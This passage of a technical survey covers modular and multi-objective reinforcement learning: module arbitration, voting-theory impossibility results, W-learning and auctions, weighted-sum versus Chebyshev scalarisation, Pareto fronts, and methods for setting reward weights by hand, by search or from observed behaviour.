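4. The arbitrator chooses a module m′ for the next state s′ and makes a Sarsa update: Q_A(s, m) ← (1 − α)Q_A(s, m) + α[R_A + γQ_A(s′, m′)].
5. Every module, whether or not it was in control, updates its own Q-value for the action that the agent took.

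A programmer can also train the modules beforehand and leave them unchanged while the arbitrator learns.

Multiplying a module's Q-values by 10 doesn't change which action it ranks highest, and the arbitrator uses only that action. When the rabbit, wolf and food stand in a row, giving control to the food module moves the rabbit into the wolf and is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.5 to the arbitrator. Giving control to the wolf module is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95, so the arbitrator picks the wolf module and the rabbit steps left, however the modules' Q-values are scaled.

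In the experiment, Arbi-Q scored about as well as GM-Sarsa on the original scales, and the tenfold rescaling did not lower its scores. It performed equally well with Q-learning modules, whose overestimates distort a sum of their values. The design closely resembles Lin's hierarchical Q-learning. Humphrys had already noticed the same property in Lin's method, where changing a module's only non-zero reward from 1 to any other positive number does not change the actions it suggests.

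Arbi-Q saves less memory than a plain sum of small modules. For the rabbit, an arbitrator that needs the full state must learn 15,625 × 2 = 31,250 values, half as many as a single learner with four actions. With four modules, it would save nothing. The arbitrator also cannot send the rabbit east in the earlier example, because no module ranks east first.

### Five conditions that cannot all hold

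Choosing one action for several modules resembles an election, and the mathematics of voting limits what any arbitrator can do. Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, made this connection. Simpkins and Isbell list the five conditions that an ideal arbitrator would meet:

- **Universality:** it can handle any set of modules.
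- **Unanimity:** if every module prefers action A, the agent takes A.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the choice between A and B depends only on how the modules rate A and B, and not on any third action.
- **Scale invariance:** rescaling one module's Q-values doesn't change the choice.
- **No dictator:** no single module always gets its way.

With three or more actions, no arbitrator meets all five. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved the original theorem for voters who only rank the candidates. Simpkins and Isbell take the version with scale invariance from a 1980 paper by Kevin Roberts, which deals with voters who assign numerical values.

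The first part of the argument is that scale invariance removes the strength of preferences. A change of scale here includes shifting the zero point as well as stretching the units, since neither affects what a module would do on its own. If the food module rates A at 1.0 and B at 0.9, a programmer can rescale these values to 1 and 0, or to 100 and −100. Independence prevents the arbitrator from using a third action to measure the strength of a preference, so it can use only each module's ranking of the two actions.

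Rankings alone then lead to a dictator. Suppose the food module ranks north above east, the wolf module ranks east above north, and the arbitrator follows the food module. Suppose also that when south is added, the food module's order is north, east, south and the wolf module's is east, south, north. The arbitrator still puts north above east, and it puts east above south because both modules do. To be consistent, it must put north above south, although only the food module does. By independence, the arbitrator therefore follows the food module whenever that module ranks north above south and the wolf module ranks south above north. Repeating the argument for other pairs shows that the arbitrator follows the food module in every disagreement, which makes the food module the dictator. If the arbitrator had followed the wolf module on north and east, the wolf module would be the dictator, and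 a tie between north and east leads to a contradiction. The argument requires at least three actions.

The shifting zero point is essential. If every Q-value were positive and only the units could vary, an arbitrator could multiply the modules' values instead of adding them. The product would meet the other conditions, and a change of units would multiply every action's product by the same factor.

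A weighted sum with positive weights violates scale invariance but satisfies the other four conditions. Harsanyi's theorem, a separate argument for weighted sums, also leaves the scales unspecified. Arbi-Q violates the ban on dictators. Its arbitrator acts as the "benevolent dictator" that Bhat and colleagues had argued for, a special module that makes the final choice. They had not specified how that module should choose.

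Simpkins and Isbell add that the remaining conditions still hold "by Arrow's theorem", but this doesn't follow. The theorem shows that no method can satisfy all five conditions, not that a method that violates one must satisfy the other four. Arbi-Q also violates independence. Suppose the food module ranks north first, the wolf module ranks south first, and the arbitrator follows the food module. A new action then becomes available, a shortcut to the food where the wolf usually catches the rabbit. The food module, which ignores the wolf, now ranks the shortcut first. The arbitrator learns to follow the wolf module instead, and the rabbit goes south, although north and south are as good as they were before.

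### The arbitrator's own reward

The arbitrator can ignore the modules' reward scales because it has its own, which someone has to set. In Simpkins and Isbell's rabbit example, the overall goal, "LiveLongProsper", gives a reward of 1.0 for a meal, 0.0 for meeting the wolf and 0.5 otherwise, so one meal cancels one death. A designer who thought a death was as bad as four missed meals would have to lower the reward for meeting the wolf to −1.5. Choosing these rewards requires the same decision about priorities as choosing the weights did.

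Moving the decision still helps, because the trade-off is now in one place and in one unit, and a programmer can replace the wolf module without revising the trade-off. Adding an objective, however, requires changing the overall reward as well as adding a module. For example, Simpkins also asked programmers to write a rabbit that looks for a mate. An arbitrator whose reward counts only meals and wolves would not learn to let a mating module take control when it should.

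Simpkins and Isbell offer two rules of thumb for writing this reward: ask why the agent pursues each objective, or imagine the score in a video game. Humphrys found the reward harder to design than these rules suggest. His simulated house robot cleaned up dirt, put out fires, followed strangers, kept out of the family's way and returned to a charging plug. The overall reward gave 1 point for picking up dirt, 5 for putting out a fire and 0.1 for reaching the plug, with deductions for things like a fire left burning. Under one reward function he designed, the best policy was to jump in and out of the plug non-stop.

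### Normalising the values

Where no overall reward exists, a designer can try to put the modules on a common scale before adding them. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) addresses this problem for modules that represent moral theories, such as one that maximises happiness and one that forbids lying. Each theory is weighted by its credence, the degree of belief that the agent or its designer has in it. If one theory counts in "utils" and another in "micro-utils", the second has undue influence, and there is no agreed way to convert between happiness and honesty. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore call for "proportional say", which means that a theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on its scale.

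Their method, variance voting, takes the action with the largest value of

Σ Cᵢ (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / σᵢ

Here Cᵢ is the credence and μᵢ(s) is the theory's average Q-value over the actions in state s. The divisor σᵢ measures how much the theory's Q-values typically differ between actions. The method computes σᵢ by taking the variance of these Q-values in each state, averaging it over the states the agent visits, and taking the square root. Multiplying a theory's rewards by 10 multiplies both the numerator and σᵢ by 10, so the change cancels out. Because σᵢ is the same in every state, a theory still has more influence in states where its Q-values differ more between actions. Once σᵢ stops changing, the method is a weighted sum with fixed weights Cᵢ/σᵢ.

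Dividing a module's Q-values in a single state by their standard deviation violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. The wolf module's values for north, east and south, for example, have a standard deviation of about 0.64. If the rabbit could also step west, with a Q-value of −10, the standard deviation would rise to 4.4. The module's influence on the choice between the other three moves would fall to about a seventh of what it was, even if the rabbit never went west.

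Normalising also erases real differences in stakes between modules. If the wolf could only nip the rabbit, a programmer might set the reward for meeting it to a tenth of the original. Dividing by σᵢ would restore the module's full influence, because it removes any difference in scale, whether that comes from lower stakes or a different unit. Training language models on several reward models at once raises the same problem.

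Simpkins describes a 2015 method by Zhang, Song and Ballard that gives control to the module whose Q-values have the largest standard deviation, on the grounds that this module has the strongest preference. Multiplying a module's rewards by 10 also multiplies this standard deviation by 10, so the choice of units alone can determine which module gets control.

Ecoffet and Lehman also tried Nash voting, which gives each theory an equal budget of votes. Each theory learns when to use its votes for or against particular actions, and the agent takes the action with the largest credence-weighted total. Larger rewards don't give a theory more votes. But a theory that ranks A only slightly above B may use all its votes on A, so a good compromise that no theory ranks first can't win. A theory also has no reason to hold back votes in an episode where little is at stake for it. Training often failed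 to reach a stable outcome, too.

### Letting the modules bid

Humphrys (1995), in *W-learning*, let the modules compete without an overall reward. Each module suggests its favourite action together with a number, W, and the agent follows the module with the highest W in the current state. As Humphrys, in *W-learning (Minimize the Worst Unhappiness)*, explains, the modules that lose then update their numbers:

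Wᵢ(s) ← (1 − α)Wᵢ(s) + α[Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) − (rᵢ + γ max Qᵢ(s′, a′))]

The term in square brackets compares module i's estimated value for its own highest-valued action, aᵢ, with what it got from the winner's action. W therefore estimates how much the module loses when another module is in control. The winner doesn't update its W. If it did, its W would fall towards zero, because it loses nothing while it is in control, and control would keep switching between modules.

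The wolf module loses 0.6 − (−0.8) = 1.4 if the rabbit goes north, as the food module prefers, while the food module loses 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9 if the rabbit goes south, as the wolf module prefers. The wolf module's loss is larger, so the rabbit goes south. Multiplying the food module's rewards by 10 raises its loss to 9 and sends the rabbit north instead, so W-learning is also sensitive to reward scale.

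Humphrys used this sensitivity to tune the house robot. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and varies the best candidates, searched for reward sizes for eight modules. It scored each combination by the overall reward, which the modules never received.

| Method | Points per 100 steps | Values to store |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written strict order of priorities | 8.6 | None |
| Single Q-learner | 6.3 | 10.8 million |
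| Hierarchical Q-learning | 13.6 | 9.6 million |
| Module with the highest Q-value wins | 15.3 | 1,440 |
| W-learning, each module sees part of the state | 13.4 | 1,600 |
| W-learning with W-values for full states | 14.9 | 9.6 million |
| Negotiated W-learning | 18.2 | 1,440 |

Negotiated W-learning calculates the losses directly from the modules' Q-values at each step, which is possible when all modules share the same actions. The comparison favours the last four methods, since hierarchical Q-learning had only five modules and no search over reward sizes. The ranking also doesn't hold for every task. Simpkins and Isbell report that negotiated W-learning does worse than GM-Sarsa on problems like the rabbit's.

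*Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimisation in Autonomous Systems* (2024) describes a version of W-learning that uses neural networks to balance a computer system's response time against its configuration cost. Each objective has one network for Q-values and another for W-values, and the system still takes the best action for the objective with the highest W-value. Response time and configuration cost have no common unit, so the designer's choice of reward scales can determine which objective that is.

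A module that could choose its own bid might always bid high. Shabadi and Mallik (2026), in *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives*, prevent this by deducting from the module's reward a penalty proportional to its bid. The winner controls the agent for a fixed number of steps. They prove that if only the winner is penalised, the module with the most to gain from control wins in any equilibrium without randomised bids, provided its lead is large enough and the bidding limit high enough. If every module is penalised, that module is less certain to win. With at least three modules, it wins three quarters of the time when it has twice as much to gain as the runner-up.

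The auction substantially outperformed single policies on two Atari games and on a grid where a robot brings food to cats, but the payments don't solve the problem of scale. If a module's rewards are multiplied by ten, it has ten times as much to gain, while the payment per unit of bid stays the same. Shabadi and Mallik avoid this problem because their objectives are all of one kind, such as reaching different cats, and can use copies of the same module.

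### Scale-free control with compromises

Arbi-Q and the bidding methods all give control to one module at a time. Gupta, Anand and colleagues (2021), in *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning*, kept Arbi-Q's separate overall reward but returned to adding Q-values. Their arbitrator, GRACIAS, learns from the overall reward to output a weight between 0 and 1 for each module in each state, and the agent takes the action with the largest weighted sum. If a module's values are ten times too large, the arbitrator can learn a smaller weight for it. The agent can also once again choose an action such as east, which no module ranks first.

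Gupta and colleagues compared the methods on a rabbit world, a racetrack and the Atari game Qbert, with five training runs each. When the modules' reward scales were mismatched, simply adding Q-values led to poor policies, while GRACIAS learned good ones, and did so faster than a single deep Q-learner. The scales did not affect Arbi-Q, but it learned slowly and ended with worse policies than GRACIAS. In the rabbit world, the predator follows the rabbit almost constantly, so the rabbit can be killed when the food module has control and doesn't eat when the predator module does.

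That result is less favourable to Arbi-Q than Simpkins and Isbell's own experiment, in which Arbi-Q matched GM-Sarsa's scores. Gupta and colleagues note that the published learning curves use different horizontal scales, which hide that Arbi-Q needed orders of magnitude more training.

Wolf and Musolesi (2023), in *Heterogeneous Knowledge for Augmented Modular Reinforcement Learning*, also found that blending modules worked better than selecting one. Their modules include learned policies, hand-written rules and databases of past behaviour. Each module outputs a probability for every action, which gives them a common format because the probabilities always add up to one. Across four environments, a learned weighted average of these probabilities needed less training than the methods they compared it with, while selecting one module at a time made training noisier.

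GRACIAS needs the overall reward, and at first it learns slightly more slowly than plain addition because it has to find the weights as well as the modules' values. When Gupta and colleagues searched for well-matched reward scales, plain addition did as well as the single deep Q-learner in the rabbit world and on the racetrack. On Qbert, plain addition did not learn a good policy at any scale they tried, which they attribute to modules whose importance changes from state to state.

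## Which behaviours a weighted sum can produce

A designer who has settled the reward scales and can compute the best policy for any weights still has to choose the weights. For any reasonable compromise, some choice of weights will produce it if the agent may choose its actions at random, but there may be no such weights if the agent must always take the same action in the same state.

### Policies as points

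With two objectives, a designer can plot each policy as a point on a graph, with its expected return on the first objective, V₁, on the horizontal axis and its expected return on the second, V₂, on the vertical axis. All points with the same weighted sum w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ lie on a straight line, and the ratio of the weights sets the line's slope. Moving the line up and to the right raises the sum, so the best policy for these weights is the last point the line touches as it moves in that direction.

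Roijers and colleagues use the example of a mine owner to show what this procedure can miss. Two sites each have a single, different mineral, and a mixed site has both but less of each. The owner prefers the mixed site because it serves clients with different interests. Suppose an expedition brings back 10 tonnes of copper from the copper site, 10 tonnes of zinc from the zinc site, or 4 tonnes of each from the mixed site. With a weight of w on copper and 1 − w on zinc, the sites score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so the copper site or the zinc site always scores at least 5, and no weights select the mixed site.

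On the graph, (4, 4) lies below the line joining the other two points. If the mixed site yielded (6, 6), it would lie above that line and have the highest weighted sum for any copper weight between 0.4 and 0.6.

All three sites are Pareto-optimal, since switching from any of them to another yields more of one mineral and less of the other. The set of all Pareto-optimal policies is the Pareto front. A convex coverage set needs only one best policy for each choice of weights, so here the copper and zinc sites are enough. An owner who sells everything at market prices loses nothing by ignoring the mixed site, because it never earns the most. Leaving it out does matter to an owner who values having both minerals for reasons the prices don't reflect.

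### Average returns and single runs

The owner could also toss a coin before each expedition and go to the copper site on heads and the zinc site on tails. The average return is then (5, 5), which beats the mixed site on both minerals. But every expedition comes back with 10 tonnes of one mineral and none of the other.

Suppose the owner makes an alloy from equal parts of copper and zinc, so the scarcer metal limits how much alloy can be made. The coin is the better plan in the long run if the owner can store minerals between expeditions, but it produces no alloy if each load has to go straight into the furnace.

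| Plan | Average return | Smaller of the two averages | Average of the smaller amount per expedition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper site | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed site | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| Coin toss | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |

The last two columns show different goals. One is the utility of the average return, where utility means how good an outcome is for the user, and the other is the utility of each run, averaged over runs. These are equal for a weighted sum but can differ for functions that favour balance, such as the minimum. Ganesh and Aggarwal (2026), in *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, state that for any concave function, the utility of the average return is never below the average utility.

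The right goal depends on whether a good run can make up for a bad one. Roijers and colleagues point out that tossing a coin to choose a patient's treatment may be inappropriate, however good the average results look. *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives autonomous driving as a case where users care about the distribution of returns, and extends Pareto optimality from expected returns to whole distributions.

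If the choice recurs within a run, an agent can serve both objectives without randomising. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example from earlier work with one state and three actions, whose rewards are (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). At a discount factor of 0.9, always taking the balanced action is worth (10, 10), while alternating between the other two is worth about (15.8, 14.2). Alternating is better on both objectives at any discount factor above 0.5, but the agent has to keep track of time because the state never changes.

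An agent that aims to balance its objectives may also need to remember its earlier rewards. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2025) gives an example in which an agent has already collected (10, 0) and can now add either (0, 10) or (5, 5). The utility function multiplies the smaller total by 0.8 and the larger by 0.2, then adds the results. If only the new rewards count, (5, 5) is better, with a score of 5 against 2. But over the whole run (0, 10) is better, because it brings the totals to (10, 10), which scores 10, while (5, 5) brings them to (15, 5), which scores 7. Under a weighted sum, the earlier rewards would add the same amount to both options and could not change the choice.

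### What random policies make possible

The coin toss fills the gap between two points on the graph, and the same argument applies to whole decision problems. For a given policy, let μ(s, a) be the discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. A visit on the first step counts as 1, a visit on the next step as γ, and so on. The expected return on objective i is then

Vᵢ = Σ μ(s, a)Rᵢ(s, a)

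where the sum runs over all states and actions. Tossing a coin at the start to choose between two policies averages their values of μ, and therefore their returns. A biased coin can reach any other point on the line between them. The set of achievable returns is therefore convex, which means that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points.

The agent can get the same μ without tossing the coin at the start, by choosing action a in state s with probability μ(s, a) divided by the total of μ over all actions in that state. Suppose a corridor has a goal at each end, the agent starts in the middle, and the coin decides between "always left" and "always right". The equivalent policy randomises only in the middle, because an agent that is left of the middle can only have got there by going left, and likewise on the right. After its first step, the agent therefore goes straight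 to the goal on that side.

This result corrected a common belief. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, note that for more than a decade researchers had taken the returns of policies based on the current state to form irregular shapes, and had blamed weighted sums for missing parts of the Pareto front. They proved that the set is convex once such policies may randomise. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, sets out what follows for problems with finitely many states and actions:

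- The achievable returns form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners, and deterministic policies reach every corner.
- If every weight is above zero, any policy that maximises the weighted sum is Pareto-optimal.
- Every Pareto-optimal policy maximises the weighted sum for some weights that are all above zero.

Without the condition on the weights, the agent could give up some of one resource without gaining any of the other. If copper had all the weight, for example, a site yielding (10, 0) would tie with one yielding (10, 3), and the agent might choose the first.

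In *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove matching results for tasks of fixed length. They also show that for deterministic policies, positive weights still give Pareto-optimal policies, but some Pareto-optimal policies, like the mixed site, are not best under any weights.

Roijers and colleagues conclude that a designer need only compute a convex coverage set of deterministic policies if the utility is a weighted sum, or if the agent may randomise and the user cares about average returns. The designer needs the full Pareto front only when the agent must be deterministic and the utility is non-linear. Siddique and colleagues make the broader claim that the convex coverage set always contains a best policy for their fairness function. The mine is a counterexample when only deterministic policies are allowed, because the mixed site scores 4 and the other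 two score 2 each. The claim holds there only if the agent may use the coin toss, whose average return scores 5.

The derivation also requires all objectives to share the same transition probabilities and discount factor, because otherwise a single μ cannot describe them all. Grand-Clément examines objectives that are returns under different models of the world, where an agent may need to remember its history to reach parts of the Pareto front. Finding the best policy for two equally weighted models is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

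### Ties and sudden changes

The theorems guarantee that suitable weights exist, but an algorithm may still fail to find the policy. In the mine, the coin toss is a best plan only when both weights are exactly 0.5. If the copper weight rises to 0.501, the copper site alone is best. Even at equal weights, every other mixture of the copper and zinc sites also scores 5, and so does going to the copper site every time. An algorithm that maximises the score therefore need not return the even mixture, and most algorithms favour deterministic policies.

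A two-state problem from Lu and colleagues shows how this affects behaviour. Its two actions, A and B, each lead to either state with equal probability, and the discount factor is 0.5. The returns below are for an agent that starts in the first state.

| Action in the first state | Action in the second state | Returns | Weights on the first objective that select it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | (4, 8.5) | Below 1/6 |
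| A | A | (6.5, 8) | Between 1/6 and 1/2 |
| B | A | (12.5, 2) | Above 1/2 |
| B | B | (10, 2.5) | None |

Raising the first weight from 0.2 to 0.49 leaves both returns unchanged. Raising it from 0.49 to 0.51 nearly doubles the return on the first objective and cuts the return on the second by three quarters. The weighted score rises only from 7.27 to 7.36 in that second step, so a designer who tracks only the score would hardly notice. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the best achievable score is a convex, piecewise-linear function of the weights. The returns jump where two linear pieces meet, although the score is continuous there.

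The last row is another mixed site. No deterministic policy beats (10, 2.5) on both objectives, but no choice of weights selects it. A suitable mixture of (6.5, 8) and (12.5, 2) has a higher average return on both objectives.

Each step from one selected policy to the next in this table changes the action in only one state. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, prove that this is true of neighbouring corners for almost all rewards and transition probabilities, provided the agent has some chance of starting in any state. Their algorithm uses this result to find the front without sampling weights. It solves the problem once for an arbitrary set of positive weights, evaluates every policy that differs from the solution in one state, keeps those on the front, and repeats the process from each new corner. Sampling weights almost never hits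 the exact values at which several policies tie, so it misses the edges and flat sides of the front. With two objectives, joining neighbouring corners with straight lines restores them, but with three or more it is harder to tell which corners to join. The algorithm needs a known model and can take a lot of computation. In the rabbit's joint problem, with 15,625 states and four moves, each corner has 46,875 policies to check.

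Lu and colleagues smooth out the jumps instead. They add to every reward a term that is strongly concave in the agent's action probabilities, so that for any weights one random policy is best. In the mine, let p be the probability of going to the copper site and add −5(p − 0.5)² to the score. The best p is then 2w − 0.5, where w is the copper weight, so p rises steadily from 0 to 1 as w goes from 0.25 to 0.75, instead of jumping at 0.5. The extra term changes the problem slightly, since the agent gives up some weighted reward to act more randomly. In simulated robot tasks, their method gave more consistent results across random seeds than other methods based on weighted sums.

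### Chebyshev scalarisation

Another way to reach the mixed site is to change the scoring rule. Chebyshev scalarisation (also spelled Tchebycheff) first finds the best return that any policy can achieve on each objective alone, Vᵢ*. It then scores a policy by its largest weighted shortfall from these values and picks the policy with the lowest score:

largest value over i of wᵢ(Vᵢ* − Vᵢ)

Most versions add a small constant to each Vᵢ*, which makes little difference here. In the mine, the best return is 10 for each mineral. The mixed site falls short by 6 on both minerals, and each of the other sites falls short by 10 on one. With equal weights, the mixed site has the lowest score, 3 against 5 for each of the others, so it is chosen. The same is true for any copper weight between 0.375 and 0.625.

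The rule also resolves the ties. If the owner can choose a site by tossing a biased coin, a copper weight of 0.7 makes it best to go to the copper site 70 per cent of the time, for an average return of (7, 3). Every other weight picks out its own mixture. Qiu and colleagues prove that varying the weights lets the rule reach every Pareto-optimal policy, deterministic or random. However, if several policies tie for the lowest score, some may be wasteful, as (10, 0) is when (10, 3) is available.

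Under this rule, the weights no longer set a fixed exchange rate between objectives, because a gain on an objective counts only when that objective has the largest weighted shortfall.

### Deep Sea Treasure

Researchers often test these methods on Deep Sea Treasure, a grid in which a submarine looks for treasure. More valuable treasures lie further away, and each step carries a penalty of 1, so the objectives are treasure and time. The standard concave version has ten Pareto-optimal solutions, one for each treasure, and the intermediate solutions lie below the line between the two extremes.

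Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, compared three methods on this version. Two were forms of Q-learning, one with a weighted sum and one with Chebyshev scalarisation. Shah and Jeewa trained both of these with 11 pairs of weights, spaced 0.1 apart, for 400,000 steps per pair. The third, Pareto Q-learning, needs no weights. It stores a set of possible return vectors for each state and action and removes the dominated ones, so a single training run can find many policies. They averaged the results over ten random seeds.

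| Method | Solutions found, out of 10 | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2 | 777.7 |
| Chebyshev | 3 | 779.3 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.8 |
| True Pareto front | 10 | 801.8 |

The weighted sum found only the nearest treasure, which is one step away and has discounted returns of (1, −1), and the furthest, which is 19 steps away and has discounted returns of (18.61, −8.64). The nearest treasure has the higher weighted sum for treasure weights up to 0.3, and the furthest has the higher sum from 0.4, the next weight on the grid, upwards.

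Hypervolume, a common measure of the quality of a set of solutions, is the area of the graph that the solutions dominate, measured from a fixed bad point. The weighted sum found only two of the ten solutions but reached 97 per cent of the hypervolume of all ten, so a set can have a high hypervolume and still lack many of the available solutions.

How much the missing solutions matter depends again on whether the user cares about the average over many runs or the result of a single run. Tossing a coin to choose between the nearest and furthest treasures gives an average of about (9.8, −4.8), which is better on both objectives than (6.78, −7.46), the one solution that Pareto Q-learning missed. A user who sends out many submarines may therefore not need the treasures in between, but a user with one submarine and a deadline might need one of them.

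The Chebyshev result is much weaker than the theory allows. One likely reason is that 11 pairs of weights are too few to find ten policies. Another is that the learner applied the Chebyshev rule to its Q-values at every step. Those values cover only future rewards, but the rule should be applied to the rewards from the whole trip.

The ranking also changed in a second test, Four-Room, in which an agent collects three kinds of shape. Shah and Jeewa used 64 sets of weights. The weighted sum found 12 solutions with a hypervolume of 71, and Chebyshev scalarisation found 9 with a hypervolume of 49. Nobody knows the true Pareto front for this task, and the task was too large for Pareto Q-learning, which has to store its sets in a table.

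### What non-linear rules cost

Ordinary reinforcement learning depends on returns being additive, and a weighted sum keeps them so. Roijers and colleagues show that Chebyshev scalarisation does not. Suppose the best possible return is (3, 3), the weights are equal, and an agent receives (0, 3) and then (3, 0) without discounting. The total is (3, 3), which has no shortfall and scores 0. Scored separately, each reward has a weighted shortfall of about 1.5, for a sum of about 3. A learner therefore cannot score each reward as it arrives and add up the results, and the modules' Q-values no longer combine into one value that the agent can maximise in each state.

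Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly in small steps, avoid part of this problem. For a smooth utility function f of the returns, each step follows a weighted sum of the gradients of the separate returns, where each weight is the slope of f with respect to that objective's return. For example, if f is the sum of the logarithms of the returns, each weight is 1 divided by the current return, so an objective with a low return gets a larger weight.

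The agent has to estimate those returns from a limited number of runs, which biases the weights. Suppose a weight is 1 divided by the return. If the true return is 2 and the estimates are 1 or 3 with equal probability, the correct weight is 0.5 but the average estimated weight is 0.67. Ganesh and Aggarwal show that this bias made earlier methods need a number of samples proportional to 1/ε⁴ to come within ε of the best utility, so halving the error took 16 times as many samples, compared with 4 times in ordinary reinforcement learning. Their method reduces the bias by combining estimates from batches of different sizes, which restores the ordinary rate. If f is smooth enough, a simpler method achieves the same rate.

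Chebyshev scalarisation is not smooth, because its score has a kink wherever the largest shortfall shifts from one objective to another. Qiu and colleagues rewrite it as a game in which auxiliary weights keep moving towards the objective with the largest shortfall, and they also reach a rate of 1/ε². Their algorithms work only for random policies, so efficient learning of deterministic ones remains an open problem. *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Hairi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method whose sample requirement depends on the smallest weight.

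These sample counts apply to the utility of average returns. For the average of each run's utility, *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2023) derives a version of the usual value equations that includes the time and the reward accumulated so far. This lets an agent treat a run that has already collected plenty of copper differently from one that has none, but it multiplies the number of situations the agent must evaluate.

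Non-linear rules can also perform poorly on difficult fronts. In *GraphAllocBench*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) created city-planning problems in which an agent divides resources among competing demands. They trained networks that take the weights as input, using a smoothed form of Chebyshev scalarisation, and tested them without randomness. They consider this rule more robust than a weighted sum when the front is not convex, but it still struggled on two problems whose fronts also had breaks. In one of these, an objective gives no reward until the city has produced more than five units. The agent often produced too few units to earn any reward, using up resources that could have served the other objective.

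## Setting the weights: by hand, by search and from observed behaviour

Designers mostly find weights by trial and error. They choose values, train the agent, watch what it does, and adjust the weights of the objectives it pursues too little or too much. Each round needs a full training run, and designers can't tell from a bad result alone what caused it. If a rabbit never reaches its food, the food weight may be too low, but the rabbit may also lack an input it needs or have explored too little.

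### Diagnosing a bad weighting

A separate value estimate for each reward component helps to narrow down the cause. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) adapts soft actor-critic, a standard deep reinforcement learning method, to learn such estimates. All the estimates are for the policy the agent follows, and the agent improves that policy using their weighted sum. The extra predictions make learning harder. Across eight simulated control tasks, a simple version did clearly worse than the original method, while a version with two corrections did slightly better than the original.

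A component can have a large value and still not affect the agent's decisions. If the agent expects 50 points for staying upright whatever it does next, those points cannot change its choice. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore measure how steeply the value changes with the action, which in their tasks is a set of continuous quantities such as engine thrust. They compute the slope of the total value, compute it again without one component, and take the size of the difference. In a weighted sum, this equals the component's own slope multiplied by its weight:

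influence of component i = wᵢ × |slope of Qᵢ(s, a) with respect to a|

One of their test agents is a two-legged walker on an obstacle course, which is rewarded for moving forward and penalised for falling. Early in training, the penalty for falling had more influence than the reward for progress, and the agent predicted almost no progress. An untrained walker falls far more often than it moves forward, so it can learn to stand still. When the researchers started the penalty's weight at 0.01 and raised it to 1 during training, the walkers made significantly more early progress. Agents with a constant weight of 1 also learned to walk eventually, so the right weight for a finished agent can still slow its training.

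In a simulated moon landing, the estimates revealed a fault that no change of weights would have fixed. The simulator gives the landing reward many steps after touchdown, and the agent's inputs stay the same during the delay, so the predicted landing value was flat while the true discounted return was rising. Adding the time since the craft stopped moving as an input made the predictions much more accurate.

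MacGlashan and colleagues point out that these estimates apply only to the current policy, not to the one the agent would learn under new weights. In the two-state problem from the previous section, moving the first weight from 0.49 to 0.51 made a very different policy the best one.

### Searching with a language model

An automatic search can replace the designer's judgement with a score for the finished behaviour, as Humphrys's genetic algorithm did for the house robot. In recent systems, a language model also writes the reward components. In *RF-Agent* (2026), the model receives several earlier reward functions and the values their components took during training, then combines the components that did well. *ERFSL* (2026) describes a separate search for the weights. In one test, the weight on energy use started 500 times too large, and the language model needed 5.2 adjustments on average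 to correct it.

*MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) carries a pool of reward modules from one round to the next. In each round, a language model adds, removes or revises modules to produce three versions of the pool. The system builds a reward from each version as a weighted sum of at most five modules, trains an agent on it and scores the agent on the task. Modules from versions that score close to the best result so far go into the next pool. If no version comes close, the system returns to the previous pool.

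The weights come in equal parts from the language model's proposal and from the correlation between a module's reward and the task score over training, with an allowance for delays. A module can therefore gain weight because its reward rose along with the score, even if it didn't cause the improvement. Correlation also ignores the scale of a module's reward, so the system relies on the language model to correct mismatched scales.

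In a test on three tasks, Liu and colleagues let the language model set the weights on its own. The average score fell to 64 per cent of the full system's, though most of the drop came from a block-stacking task on which even the full system scored only 0.31.

MLREF was compared on all 17 robot-control tasks with RF-Agent and EUREKA, an earlier system in which a language model rewrites the whole reward function each time. MLREF had the best average on both groups of tasks, by 25 per cent for locomotion and 7 per cent for manipulation. It did best on four of the seven locomotion tasks but only two of the ten manipulation tasks. On the other eight manipulation tasks, MLREF and RF-Agent both averaged 0.73 and EUREKA averaged 0.74.

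All of these searches need a score for the finished behaviour, which is available when a task has a clear measure of success, such as whether a robot hand has lifted a pot. No such score exists for a person walking through a room, but a researcher can observe which way they go.

### Inferring weights from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the rewards or weights that best explain observed behaviour. Rothkopf and Ballard (2013) developed a version for modular agents in *Modular inverse reinforcement learning for visuomotor behavior*. They first solve each module's task with its reward set to 1. Because a module's Q-values scale with its reward, the weights are then the only unknowns in the weighted sum Q(s, a).

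To connect values with behaviour, they assume that the agent usually but not always takes the better action. The probability of action a in state s follows the softmax rule:

P(a | s) = exp(ηQ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(ηQ(s, b))

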